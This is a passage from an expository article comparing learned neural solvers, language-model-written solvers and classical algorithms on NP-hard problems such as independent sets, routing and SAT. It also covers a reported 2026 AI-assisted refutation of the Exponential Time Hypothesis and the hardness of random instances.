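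Schuetz and colleagues reported that their method did as well as or better than existing solvers and could handle problems with millions of variables. On independent sets, however, they compared it with the Boppana–Halldórsson algorithm, which was practical only for graphs of a few hundred nodes.

Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, compared the network with a very simple greedy algorithm. It repeatedly adds the node with the fewest remaining links to the independent set, then deletes that node and its neighbours from the graph. On random graphs where every node has five links, it found independent sets 6% larger than the network's. On graphs with a million nodes, it was more than 10,000 times faster. The paper calls the algorithm a minimal benchmark because other standard methods do better. On graphs with three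 links per node, simulated annealing, which makes random changes and accepts fewer and fewer that worsen the solution, reached 98.4% of a known upper bound. The true optimum is probably about 99.0% of that bound.

Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023) replied that sparse random graphs suit greedy rules and look little like real networks, which often have a few nodes with very many links. They also pointed to their results on another problem, maximum cut, where their network came within about 1% of the best solver on a denser standard benchmark. They had deliberately used a basic network and said they did not claim to beat every heuristic. With a better architecture and $P = 10$, they reached 94.7% of the upper bound at three links per node, matching the greedy program, though a small gap remained at five. They attributed most of the slowness to an inefficient check at the end. After they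 fixed it, their running time grew as about $n^{0.8}$, compared with $n^{1.15}$ for the greedy program.

The reply shows that the first version of the network understated what the method could do, but the method still only matches a minimal benchmark and remains well behind simulated annealing. The growth rates are also less impressive than they look, because any method has to read the whole graph, so its running time can't keep growing more slowly than $n$. Even if those rates held, a method 100 times slower at a million nodes would catch up only at about 500 billion nodes.

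A broader test followed. Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025), in *Unrealized Expectations*, compared several newer methods with both the greedy rule and KaMIS, a leading designed solver. They gave the networks favourable conditions by training them on 4,000 graphs of the same kind as the test graphs and keeping the best of 20 attempts. KaMIS ran on one processor thread. These are the average sizes of the independent sets on random graphs with 1,000 nodes and an average of 100 links per node:

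| Method | Average size |
|---|---|
| KaMIS | 66.63 |
| LwD (learned) | 63.88 |
| DiffUCO (learned) | 63.55 |
| LTFT (learned) | 60.88 |
| Greedy rule | 60.63 |
| DIFUSCO (learned) | 55.38 |

KaMIS's lead over the learned solvers generally grew as graphs became larger or denser, which counts against the hope that networks would compare better on dense graphs. On two sets of real-world graphs, nearly all the solvers tied, including the greedy rule, so those graphs were probably too easy to show which solvers were better.

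LTFT, which adds one node at a time, came so close to the greedy rule's results because it had largely learned the same simple rule. On most of the denser random graphs, it picked a node with the fewest remaining links, as the greedy rule does, in more than 85% of its steps. KaMIS can also remove a node it chose earlier, which neither LTFT nor the greedy rule can do.

Learned solvers have improved since then. Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Compute Time Scaling with Recursive Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, apply one small network many times to the same problem and run many copies with different random noise. With 200 copies, their method found larger independent sets than the KaMIS reference on random graphs of 700 to 800 nodes. But the reference sets were not optimal. They average 44.87 nodes, while a sampling method that involves no learning averaged 45.05 in under a second per graph.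 Zhang and Swoboda agree with earlier researchers that a long search helps more than learning on these graphs.

### Routing in 2026

Learned solvers do best on routing. Early step-by-step networks had gaps of 15% and 21%, but Zhang and Swoboda's network reached a gap of 0.11% at 500 cities, taking 2.1 seconds per instance. It also beat every diffusion solver they compared it with at 500 and 1,000 cities.

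*Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers* (Davidovitch, Meirom and colleagues, 2026) compares a diffusion solver called ResizeCO with other learned solvers and with LKH-3, a later version of the program that found the pub tour. The learned solvers in the table below had trained on solved instances with 500 cities for the 1,000-city test and 1,000 cities for the 10,000-city test. All ran at their fastest settings, and the times are totals for the whole test set.

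| Solver | Gap, 1,000 cities | Time | Gap, 10,000 cities | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LKH-3 | 0.139% | 23 s | 0.085% | 5.6 min |
| ResizeCO | 0.208% | 5.9 s | 2.05% | 34 s |
| GenSCO | 0.245% | 20 s | 24.97% | 3.4 min |
| MaskCO | 0.662% | 23 s | 5.26% | 3.4 min |

At 1,000 cities, ResizeCO can also beat the fastest LKH-3 setting on speed and tour length if it generates more candidate tours. At 10,000 cities, it is about ten times faster than LKH-3, but its tours are 2% too long.

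The strongest result for learning is on a harder version of the travelling salesman problem, in which several vehicles of limited capacity deliver to customers from one depot. With 10,000 customers, a trained network called ResizeCO beat HGS, a respected hand-designed solver, on both speed and quality. ResizeCO took 50 minutes over the test set and found routes 0.1% shorter than the reference routes, which HGS had taken 512 hours to find. A quick run of HGS took 2.2 hours and found routes 0.85% longer than the reference. Since ResizeCO improved on the reference routes, HGS had fallen short of optimal even in its long run. This left more room for improvement than in the travelling salesman problem, where LKH-3 is nearly perfect.

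ResizeCO, however, combines a network with a search adapted from the methods in LKH. The network produces a tour, and the search then improves it on a graphics processor. Zhang and Swoboda found that at 10,000 cities, hybrids that run such a search inside their loop beat the more general neural solvers and used less compute.

### Larger and less familiar instances

A common weakness of trained networks is that they can do very well at sizes close to those they trained on and badly at larger ones. GenSCO is the clearest example, with a gap in the table that rises from 0.245% to about 25%. Davidovitch and colleagues addressed this by also training ResizeCO on large unsolved maps, with the length of its own routes as the training signal. This reduced the gap at 500 cities from 2.71% to 0.33% for a network trained on 100 cities.

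Some methods don't need training at the larger size. *Self-Supervised Combinatorial Optimization with Constraints via Frank-Wolfe* (2026) reports that a model trained on 100 cities stayed competitive at 500 and 1,000. But its solver includes a linear program that forbids separate loops, the rule needed in the six-city example. That rule works at any size, and the solver's conventional steps take most of the running time.

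Changing the kind of map can worsen a routing network's results as much as changing the map's size. Most routing networks train on cities scattered evenly at random over a square. On standard collections of real-world instances, ResizeCO's gap was 5.4% for travelling salesman maps with 12,000 to 14,000 cities and 8.6% for delivery problems with 7,000 to 15,000 customers. The gap on delivery problems was much larger than on artificial maps, though some of the increase may come from better reference solutions, since researchers have worked on the real-world instances for years.

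Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *FrontierCO*, built a benchmark around this problem. They gathered instances of eight NP-hard problems from competitions and public libraries, and gave 16 systems up to an hour on each instance. LEHD, whose developers had reported a gap of 0.72% on an older travelling salesman benchmark, scored 10% on the easier set and 77% on the harder one. The second figure doesn't mean that its tours were typically 77% too long, because the benchmark caps the gap at 100% and gives that score to any failure. The largest map has ten million cities, so LEHD would have to run its network ten million times to build one tour, and it returned nothing within the hour. (Some of the 16 systems had a language model write the solver's code, and a few of these programs beat the designed solvers.)

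Feng and colleagues also removed the network from two systems to see how much it contributed. The first two methods in this table and LKH-3 are for the travelling salesman problem. The rest are for deciding where to open warehouses of limited capacity.

| Method | Average gap on the easier set |
|---|---|
| 2-opt alone | 20.09% |
| DIFUSCO (network and 2-opt) | 4.19% |
| LKH-3 | 0.03% |
| SCIP alone | 6.50% |
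| SCIP with Gasse's network | 3.22% |
| Gurobi | 0.00% |

Both networks helped a great deal, but the methods they improved were fairly weak, and the best hand-designed solver still performed far better. Feng and colleagues say it is unclear whether a network would help as much inside a strong solver.

Feng and colleagues trained graph networks on the Steiner tree problem, the one that Aaronson tried to solve with soap. The networks quickly learned to predict the extra junctions when distances followed ordinary geometry, but made no progress on graphs without that geometry. This suggests that what they learn from their training data depends on geometry. In ordinary geometry, a point's near neighbours provide a lot of information about the best solution, and a network that passes messages between neighbours can use it. Success on geometric problems is therefore weak evidence that these networks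 would work on NP-hard problems without such geometry.

### Satisfiability and advice to exact solvers

Networks that try to solve formulas by themselves are further behind than those for routing. Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, tested NeuroSAT and its successor QuerySAT on random formulas with up to 256 variables. They trained the networks on formulas of the same kind and let them run for longer on larger ones, which improved the results considerably. As a rival they used focused Metropolis search, a version of the random-flipping method in Williams's notes that usually rejects flips that make things worse. The scores are percentages of the formulas that at least one method could satisfy:

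| Method | Three literals per clause | Four literals per clause |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.5% | 47.5% |
| QuerySAT | 92.4% | 66.6% |
| Focused Metropolis search | 99.98% | 95.2% |

The networks were also slower. On formulas with 1,024 variables and three literals per clause, the search took 1.8 seconds on average, NeuroSAT took 14.6 and QuerySAT took 134. Those times exclude training, which took about half an hour for each pass through the data. Skenderi and colleagues could train the networks in a reasonable time only on formulas with up to 256 variables, and the networks performed worse on larger ones.

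Using a network to advise a CDCL solver is more promising. *Learning to Rank the Initial Branching Order of SAT Solvers* (Eriksson, Poesia and colleagues, 2026) used a network to predict, before the search began, which variables the solver should guess first. This produced significant speed-ups on random formulas and on artificial ones made to resemble industrial problems, including some much larger than those in the training set. It didn't help with formulas that had very many variables or with harder industrial ones, partly because CDCL keeps updating its activity scores and soon overwrites the advice. Other systems periodically reset the scores to the network's predictions, but *Learning from Algorithm Feedback* (2025) notes that the frequency of these resets needs careful tuning.

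SAT-ACT gives advice during the search instead. To collect training data, Sun and colleagues pause a solver, try several guesses from the same state, and let each run continue separately. They count one guess as better than another only if the evidence is consistent, for example if it led to no more contradictions, deductions, guesses or restarts, and to fewer of at least one. A network learns to rank guesses from these comparisons and then guides the solver without any trial runs. It reduced search on three families of formulas and improved the standard score on SAT Competition benchmarks, which is the average solving time with each failure counted as twice the time limit. The competition result is better evidence than success on random formulas alone, because the competition includes problems from real applications.

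### Where training pays

Published running times usually exclude training time. Wu and colleagues allowed up to 96 hours of training on a graphics processor for each kind of graph. If a network took that long to train and then saved one second per instance, it would have to solve 345,600 instances to make up for the training time. A parcel company that plans similar routes in the same cities every day might solve that many, but someone with a single large problem would not make up the time.

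Producing the training data may take more computation than the training. Zhang and Swoboda trained their 1,000-city network on 64,000 maps that hand-designed solvers had solved. Networks trained this way depend on the solvers they are compared against, although methods like ResizeCO's need solutions only for small instances. Zhang and Swoboda also had some success with training that used no outside solutions. On the independent set problem, a network that started without any solutions and kept its own best answers matched or beat KaMIS on 42% of its training graphs.

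Tight time limits also favour learning, because most of the computation is done before the instance arrives. Davidovitch and colleagues suggest using learned solvers to reroute vehicles already on the road, or to let a planner try out changes and see new routes within seconds. A gap of 2% may not matter much in these cases, but it matters more when a firm has all night to plan, since LKH-3 can then get closer to the optimum without any training.

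None of the networks that propose solutions can prove that a solution is optimal. Proving that LKH's pub tour was the shortest took 250 years of computing time, and a better proposal would not have reduced that. A network that chose better ways to split the problem into subproblems might have. The branch-and-bound stage took about three hours per subproblem on average, so even a slow network would have added almost nothing to the running time. But it would have had to learn from much smaller tours, because nobody had thousands of solved instances with 50,000 pubs.

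## AI systems that write the algorithm

Each network in these comparisons has to be run on every instance, but a language model can write a solver once, and the solver then runs without the model. In the FrontierCO benchmark, a few programs written by language models beat the hand-designed solvers. People can also read and repair such a program, test it on any instance, and sometimes prove that it is correct or fast on all of them, whereas a network's test results apply only to instances from the same source as the test set.

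SAT is especially suitable because a checker can verify both "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable" answers, so nobody has to trust the solver. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, had an AI agent write hundreds of SAT solvers and checked their answers this way. On one formula, the checker rejected the answer of a solver built for chip-routing problems. The solver read its input in 64-kilobyte pieces and lost any minus sign that fell on the boundary between two pieces, which turned "not $x$" into "$x$". The cause of a neural network's wrong answer is rarely this easy to find and fix.

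### Propose, score, keep the best

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, popularized a loop in which the system gives a language model some of the best programs so far and the model writes a new one. An automatic test scores the new program, and the system keeps it for later rounds if it does well. The method can work even when most of the new programs are failures, because the test rejects them.

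One of FunSearch's tasks was bin packing, or fitting items of different sizes into as few equal-sized bins as possible. The problem is NP-hard when all the items are known in advance. FunSearch worked on the version in which items arrive one at a time and the program has to place each before seeing the next. FunSearch evolved only the function that scores each bin for the current item, and people wrote the rest of the program.

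A traditional rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it. Suppose two bins have 5 and 7 units of space left, and items of size 4, 5 and 3 arrive in that order. Best fit puts the 4 in the first bin, which leaves 1 and 7. The 5 then goes in the second bin, leaving 1 and 2, and the 3 needs a new bin. FunSearch found rules that use a nearly full bin only when the item fits very tightly, and otherwise use a bin with more room if there is one. Such a rule puts the 4 in the second bin, which leaves 5 and 3, so the other two items fit exactly.

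FunSearch's rules needed fewer bins than best fit on the instance collections DeepMind tried. But if an item of size 7 had followed the 4, best fit would have had room for it and the new rule would not. Like a trained network, the rule is better only for some instance distributions, but a reader can see why in a few lines of code.

DeepMind's later system AlphaEvolve applies the loop to longer programs. According to *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), it evolves a complete file of up to hundreds of lines, can spend hours scoring a candidate, and needs only thousands of attempts from the language model.

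### Evolving whole SAT solvers

Competitive SAT solvers are large programs, and early attempts let the language model change only a small part of one. AutoSAT, which Yiwen Sun and others developed, starts from a simplified solver and rewrites at most nine of its rules of thumb. The resulting solvers beat MiniSat, an older solver, on 12 of 19 sets of formulas, but beat the leading solver, Kissat, on only four.

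Yu and colleagues, most of them at the chipmaker NVIDIA, let AI agents rewrite entire SAT solvers. Their system, SATLUTION, started from five solvers that had entered the 2024 SAT Competition, with tens of thousands of lines of code in hundreds of files. In each cycle, one Claude model planned a change and another made it. The system then checked the new solver's answers and proofs and timed it on the 400 formulas of the 2024 competition, using 800 processor nodes. Over 70 cycles, the system discarded 11 versions that crashed on some formulas, four that failed the checks on their answers or proofs, and nine that were much slower than before.

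By about the fiftieth cycle, SATLUTION's solver had overtaken the 2025 competition winner on the 2024 formulas. That comparison favours SATLUTION, which had been tuning itself on those formulas. The fairer test used the formulas of the 2025 competition, which had played no part in the tuning. Each solver had 5,000 seconds per formula:

| Solver | 2025 formulas solved |
|---|---|
| SATLUTION, best three versions | 347, 345 and 344 |
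| AE-Kissat-MAB, winner in 2025 | 334 |
| kissat-public, second in 2025 | 331 |

The best version solved 13 more formulas than the winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, or about 4%. Yu and colleagues ran all the solvers on their own machines, which were somewhat faster than the competition's, so comparing the best version's 347 with the two competition entries' official counts of 327 and 321 would exaggerate the gain. Yu and colleagues describe the 2025 winners as human-designed, but Green and colleagues report that AE-Kissat-MAB's developers had used a language model to optimise an existing solver. The comparison with the winner is therefore partly between two AI-assisted methods.

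In 2026 the SAT Competition's organisers gave AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers their own categories and awards, and made them ineligible for the regular prizes, according to the competition's *Competition Tracks*. Satsuma-iter+kissat won the main track and solved 276 formulas, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a research group's account of the conference where the results came out. Because AI-written solvers were ineligible for that prize, the result doesn't show that every one of them did worse. Green and colleagues say that a general-purpose solver they assembled from more than a hundred of their AI-written ones won the SAT track that year.

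### A new solver for each kind of formula

SATLUTION looked for one solver that does well on everything. Green and colleagues instead had a coding agent write a separate solver for each family of formulas. They used 31,809 formulas that the SAT community had collected over more than twenty years and sorted into 189 families, each with a common origin. The agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote each solver from scratch using 80% of the family's formulas, and Green and colleagues tested it on the rest. An average run took an hour and a half and cost $37.

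For each family, they compared the specialist with whichever of the last four competition winners did best on that family's training formulas. The specialists did better on 121 of the 189 families. On average, their scores, calculated as in the SAT Competition, were 12 times better without the time for checking answers and five times better with it. In one family, the specialist's score was 917 times better than the designed solver's without checking time but more than three times worse with it, because the specialist had found a proof that was quick to write but slow to check.

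According to Green and colleagues, the agents picked suitable algorithms from the literature and invented no new ones. Many of the specialist solvers first recover the original problem from the formula. One recognises formulas that encode the placement of rooks on a chessboard and proves them unsatisfiable by counting, since there are more rooks than the rows can hold.

Parity constraints show how large the effect of recovering a problem can be. Suppose a formula requires that $x$ and $y$ differ, that $y$ and $z$ differ, and that $x$ and $z$ differ. With 1 for true and 0 for false, these conditions become

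$$x + y = 1, \qquad y + z = 1, \qquad x + z = 1,$$

where only odd and even matter. Every variable appears twice, so the left sides add up to an even number, while the right sides add up to 3. The conditions therefore contradict each other. With thousands of such equations, this kind of elimination still takes polynomial time, whereas the clause-learning method of most solvers (CDCL) can need an exponentially long proof. The family was easy all along, and writing it as a SAT formula had hidden this from a general solver. A thousandfold speed-up on such formulas is a real gain for their users but gives no evidence that the hard instances of SAT have become easier.

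Specialists fail on formulas unlike those they were trained on, as one would expect. The worst result came from a family of eleven formulas, one of which had its variables renamed and its clauses reordered. That formula was in the test set, with nothing like it in the training set, and the specialist scored 10,000 times worse than its opponent. But most specialists check a formula for the structure they expect and decline to answer if it's missing, whereas a network usually gives some answer to any input.

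Specialising a solver is worthwhile only for people with many similar formulas. In simulations, running an existing solver was usually best for small workloads, while some form of specialisation was best for most families of formulas once the workload exceeded about 2,000. Green and colleagues also put specialised solvers into five working systems. The specialised solvers beat the built-in method on new inputs in two of these systems, both of which check whether two circuits are equivalent. Another, the software installer Conda, can use a custom solver that works on the original problem without translating it into SAT, which removes much of the potential gain from specialisation.

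### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

All these solvers save time on formulas that arise in practice, but none has a better guarantee for SAT as a whole. In October 2026, AI systems produced a better guarantee that covers every formula, though it saves no time in practice.

The refuted hypothesis, ETH, dates from 1999, when Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that 3-SAT needs $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$. Its strong version, SETH, concerns $k$-SAT, where each clause has up to $k$ literals. Under SETH, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is some $k$ for which no algorithm solves $k$-SAT in $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ steps, so no fixed saving in the exponent over trying all $2^n$ assignments is possible for every $k$. SETH implies ETH, so refuting ETH also refutes SETH.

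Decades of slow progress had made ETH plausible. The best algorithms for 3-SAT took about $1.307^n$, or $2^{0.386n}$, steps. They descend from a 1998 method that goes through the variables in random order and sets each to the value that a short deduction forces, or to a random value if none is forced. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in a catalogue of open problems, records a July 2026 improvement that lowered the base from 1.307031594 to 1.307031578.

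Three months later, the exponent's coefficient was no longer a constant. According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October, with no human input and 14 million tokens of output. OpenAI announced its own refutation of ETH on 26 October. OpenAI's algorithm works for any fixed clause length and also counts the satisfying assignments. It runs in roughly $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ time. The coefficient of $n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so it eventually falls below any positive constant $c$, which contradicts ETH.

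Both companies also wrote their results in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH. The computer confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement means what it should. Szeider checked OpenAI's statement and found it correct. Human researchers soon produced shorter proofs. The consultant John D. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who say that the main ideas were theirs and that ChatGPT helped extensively in exploring them.

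### Counting solutions by changing the formula

The idea behind one of OpenAI's algorithms is easiest to see in an example from Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, here with letters for the variables. The aim is to count the satisfying assignments of

$$(a \lor b) \land (b \lor c).$$

One way is to score each clause 1 if an assignment satisfies it and 0 if not, multiply the scores, and add the products over all eight assignments. The total is 5.

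If the two clauses had no variable in common, the program could count the solutions of each separately and multiply the counts. With 100 variables in two separate halves, that would take $2 \times 2^{50}$ trials instead of $2^{100}$. But here both clauses contain $b$, and in hard formulas clauses share variables throughout. The algorithm therefore changes the formula gradually until it splits. In the second clause only, it replaces $b$ with the blend $(1-T)b + Tc$, where $T$ is a number the program can choose. At $T = 0$ the formula is unchanged.

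When $c$ is true, the second clause scores 1 and three settings of $a$ and $b$ satisfy the first, which contributes 3 to the total. When $c$ is false, the second clause scores $(1-T)b$, so only the two settings with $b$ true contribute, $1-T$ each. The total for any $T$ is

$$3 + 2(1-T) = 5 - 2T.$$

At $T = 1$ the second clause becomes "$c$ or $c$", so the formula splits into two parts. The first part has three solutions and the second has one, which gives $3 \times 1 = 3$. If the program also has the slope, a fall of 2 for each unit of $T$, it can follow the straight line back to $T = 0$ and get 5, the number of solutions of the original formula, without counting them directly.

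For a large formula, the total is a high-degree polynomial in $T$ instead of a straight line. The program calculates the polynomial's value, slope and higher derivatives at several values of $T$ where the formula splits into groups of variables, then reconstructs the curve from them. This takes a lot of computation, partly because no value of $T$ cuts every link in a hard formula. The groups still depend on shared summaries, such as how many variables in a group are true, and the program has to go through every combination of these. The derivatives add to the computation because the formula splits exactly at the chosen value of $T$ but not right beside it.

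Making the groups smaller requires more summaries, and using fewer points requires more rates of change. The best balance that OpenAI's model found allows about $\sqrt{\log n}/(\log\log n)^2$ groups. With constants ignored, that comes to less than one group when $n = 2^{100}$, so the formula isn't split at all. (The bound in OpenAI's main theorem is slightly better than this method gives, and comes from another method that combines small tables of numbers along a network.)

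Anthropic's algorithm also combines tables, and the square root comes from its recursive structure. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes a recursion in which each level squares the number of tables but shrinks the exponent by a factor of only about $\sqrt{2}$. Halving the exponent therefore takes two levels, which raise the number of tables to its fourth power. If some exponent required a thousand tables, half that exponent would require a trillion, and a quarter would require $10^{48}$.

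### How large a formula would have to be

The hidden constant in the exponent makes the bound hard to judge, but the bound improves very slowly even without it. These are the values of $n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, with natural logarithms as in OpenAI's paper:

| Number of variables | Exponent without the constant |
|---|---|
| $2^{20}$ (about a million) | $0.71n$ |
| $2^{100}$ | $0.51n$ |
| $2^{1000}$ | $0.25n$ |
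| $2^{10000}$ | $0.11n$ |

With logarithms to base 2, the exponent at $2^{100}$ variables is about $0.66n$, which is worse than the $0.386n$ of the older algorithms. The exponent at that size is also worse with natural logarithms, and the new bound becomes better than the old one only at around $10^{79}$ variables, close to the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Dias and Lima calculate that even if the constant were 3, the general bound would beat trying every assignment only above about $10^{126}$ variables. They traced the actual constants through OpenAI's proof and found that, for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, it guarantees no improvement over trying every assignment until the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

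A program may run faster than anyone has proved, but Szeider's threshold of $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses rules that out here. Below that threshold, the version with the best proven bound is a plain exhaustive search. The version that reconstructs a curve is also an exhaustive search below about $2^{10^{10}}$ variables.

Majdoddin, working with Claude models, estimated that Anthropic's algorithm would be faster than the best older ones on general 3-SAT only above $2^{2.2 \times 10^{12}}$ variables, and found improvements that lower this to $2^{8.6 \times 10^{9}}$. He also proved, in a model that keeps only the largest term of the running time, that no algorithm with the same grid-like structure can be faster below about $2^{6000}$ variables. The proof doesn't rule out a useful algorithm with a different structure.

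Fortnow goes further, predicting on the blog Computational Complexity that no version of the new algorithms will ever beat CDCL. Majdoddin's theorem doesn't prove this. It compares guarantees for the worst formulas, which is an easier test to pass than Fortnow's, because CDCL solves many practical formulas with millions of variables far faster than any such guarantee would suggest. To compete, a later version would have to exploit the structure of practical formulas as well as CDCL does, and the new algorithms aren't designed to do that.

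### What complexity theory lost

The refutation matters to theorists because they had used ETH and SETH as premises. If ETH were true, finding the largest clique, or group of mutual acquaintances, among $n$ people would take $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$. SETH implied that no algorithm for a certain problem about lists of vectors can be much faster than comparing every pair. Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity that these conclusions may still be true, but ETH and SETH no longer support them.

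The new algorithm doesn't help with problems such as the travelling salesman because translating them into SAT makes them too large. A simple translation of a 50-city instance has one variable for each pairing of a city with a position in the tour, or 2,500 variables. Even with a slightly smaller exponent, a running time exponential in 2,500 is much worse than that of the best direct algorithms, which is exponential in 50.

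Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, argue that most of the lost results need only small changes. They replace ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), a conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. They prove that SH is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. An algorithm taking $2^{n^{0.99}}$ steps would refute SH, but the 2026 algorithms do not, because they divide the exponent by something that grows more slowly than any power of $n$.

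Under SH, an old proof based on ETH usually still works but gives a slightly weaker conclusion. For example, ETH ruled out algorithms that take $2^{o(\sqrt{n})}$ steps to find a route that visits every point of a flat map once and returns to the start. SH rules out algorithms that take $2^{n^c}$ steps for any fixed $c$ below one half, such as 0.49. SH cannot settle questions that depend on logarithmic factors in the exponent, as some of the sharpest results based on ETH did.

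Nobody has proved SH either, and before October 2026 most theorists would have called ETH safe. Majdoddin has shown that one restricted type of algorithm related to Anthropic's can't run in $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps. Dias and Lima prove that one form of OpenAI's curve method needs at least $2^{c\sqrt{n}}$ steps, for some constant $c > 0$, on typical random formulas with more than three clauses per variable. A method that ran in $2^{c\sqrt{n}}$ steps would still refute SH, and they leave open how close this one can come to that bound.

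## Random instances and cryptography: where hard cases are common

SAT solvers can handle practical formulas with millions of variables because those formulas have regularities the solvers can exploit. Random formulas have far fewer regularities, and a well-designed cipher should have none that an attacker can find. If machine learning provided most of the benefits of P = NP, it should also do well at solving random formulas and breaking ciphers.

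### Random formulas near the threshold

To make a random 3-SAT formula, a program picks three variables at random for each clause and negates each one with probability one half. Nearly all large formulas with fewer than about 4.27 clauses per variable have a satisfying assignment, and almost none with more do.

Each clause rules out one assignment in eight, so a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses has on average $2^n(7/8)^m$ satisfying assignments. For 100 variables and 427 clauses, the average is about 219,000, and it does not fall below one until there are 520 clauses. But a few formulas with enormous numbers of solutions account for most of this average, and a typical large formula becomes unsatisfiable with far fewer clauses than the average suggests.

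With two clauses per variable, a formula has so many solutions that a solver can guess badly and still find one. With twenty, wrong guesses soon lead to contradictions, so the solver can discard large groups of assignments early. Near 4.27, solutions are scarce and a wrong guess may not cause a contradiction until the solver has set many more variables. David Gamarnik's *The Overlap Gap Property* (2021) describes experiments in which running times rose sharply near the threshold and fell again on either side. NeuroSAT also did worse on random formulas than a simple random-flipping search.

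Random formulas with long clauses seem to be hard even far below the threshold. If each clause has $K$ literals and $K$ is large, solutions exist up to about $2^K \ln 2$ clauses per variable, but all known fast algorithms stop working at about $(2^K/K)\ln K$. For $K = 20$, these limits are roughly 727,000 and 157,000. A random formula with 400,000 clauses per variable would almost certainly be satisfiable, but nobody knows a fast way to find a solution.

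NP-hardness doesn't explain this gap either. Gamarnik's example is a club of $N$ members in which any two know each other with probability one half. The largest group of mutual acquaintances has about $2\log_2 N$ members, and a very simple algorithm finds one about half that size. Richard Karp asked in 1976 for a fast algorithm that does better, and nobody has found one. If P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee to come within a factor of $N^{0.99}$ of the largest group in every club. A factor of two is easy on random clubs, so this worst-case theorem greatly overstates their difficulty and can't explain why no known fast algorithm does better.

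### Solutions in distant clusters

Gamarnik's own explanation concerns how far apart the good solutions are. The overlap of two assignments is the number of variables on which they agree. A problem has the overlap gap property if any two good solutions have either a large overlap or a much smaller one, with nothing in between. The good solutions then form widely separated clusters.

This defeats any stable algorithm, meaning one for which a small change to the input changes only a small part of the output. Suppose we have two independent random formulas with the same 1,000 variables and the same number of clauses. We replace the clauses of the first with those of the second, one at a time, and run the algorithm after each replacement. Suppose also that the gap holds across the whole sequence of formulas, so that good solutions to any two of them agree on either at least 900 variables or at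 most 600.

Agreement with the algorithm's first output starts at 1,000 variables and should fall to about 500 by the last output, which solves an unrelated formula. If every output along the chain is a good solution, the agreement must drop from 900 or more to 600 or less in a single step, so the algorithm must change at least 300 variables in response to one new clause. An algorithm that never changes that many must fail to find a good solution somewhere on the chain.

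Stable methods include those that set each variable by looking only at nearby clauses and those that compute their output with low-degree polynomials. For large $K$, researchers have used the overlap gap property to rule out both kinds on random formulas. Other proofs rule out WalkSAT, which searches by randomly flipping variables, and Survey Propagation, a method devised by physicists that works very well on short clauses.

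Unstable methods can succeed even on problems with the overlap gap property. Random parity constraints, for example, can also have solutions in distant clusters, but Gaussian elimination solves them quickly. This method is unstable because changing one equation can change the values of a large share of the variables. The overlap gap property is therefore good evidence against stable methods, but it doesn't prove that a problem is hard.

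The evidence that random formulas are hard is also weaker when clauses have three literals than when they have many. For 3-SAT near 4.27 clauses per variable, it comes mainly from experiments, while the theorems about clusters and failing algorithms mostly concern much longer clauses. Gamarnik considers it entirely possible that Survey Propagation, or even a simpler related algorithm, solves random formulas with short clauses.

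### A limit on graph networks

The dispute over Schuetz's graph network and the greedy rule prompted a theorem about what such networks can do on random graphs. Gamarnik (2023), in *Barriers for the performance of graph neural networks*, starts from the fact that a node receives information only from its direct neighbours in each round, so after $R$ rounds its decision can depend only on nodes at most $R$ links away. The network in the original experiments used two rounds. On a graph with five links per node, each decision therefore depended on at most 26 nodes.

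When every node has $d$ links and $d$ is large, the largest independent set in a random graph of $n$ nodes contains about

$$\frac{2\ln d}{d}\,n$$

of them. Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan had shown that large independent sets have the overlap gap property, which limits every method of this local kind to about 85% of that size. Mustazee Rahman and Bálint Virág lowered the limit to half. Gamarnik's observation is that graph networks are local methods, so the limit applies to them whatever their update rules, however many numbers each node stores and however well someone trains them. A simple greedy algorithm already reaches half, which leaves the networks almost nothing to gain.

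The theorem requires the number of rounds to stay fixed as the graph grows. It formally covers a network with a thousand rounds, but only on graphs so large that paths of a thousand links from any node reach only a small part of the graph. In a random graph with a million nodes and five links each, a path of about ten links is enough to get from one node to almost any other. The theorem doesn't cover networks that run for more rounds on larger inputs, as in the tests of NeuroSAT and its successor, or networks whose output is passed to a conventional search.

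The limit also requires many links per node. With three links per node, Schuetz's improved network did far better than half the optimum, so the limit does not apply there. Gamarnik says that proving an overlap gap for small numbers of links, such as five per node, will need sharper mathematics, and he leaves open whether a more sophisticated network could beat the best greedy rules on such graphs.

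His other result is for a version of maximum cut in which each link joins an even number of nodes, at least four. Ordinary maximum cut probably has no overlap gap, and message-passing algorithms come close to the optimum on large random graphs. The paper doesn't cover 3-SAT. It reports a conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can do better than half the optimum on independent sets, but proving that would also prove P ≠ NP.

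### Training data that comes with answers

Supervised training requires instances with known answers, which are hard to produce in bulk. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, prove that any fast method of generating them restricts which instances the network can be trained on.

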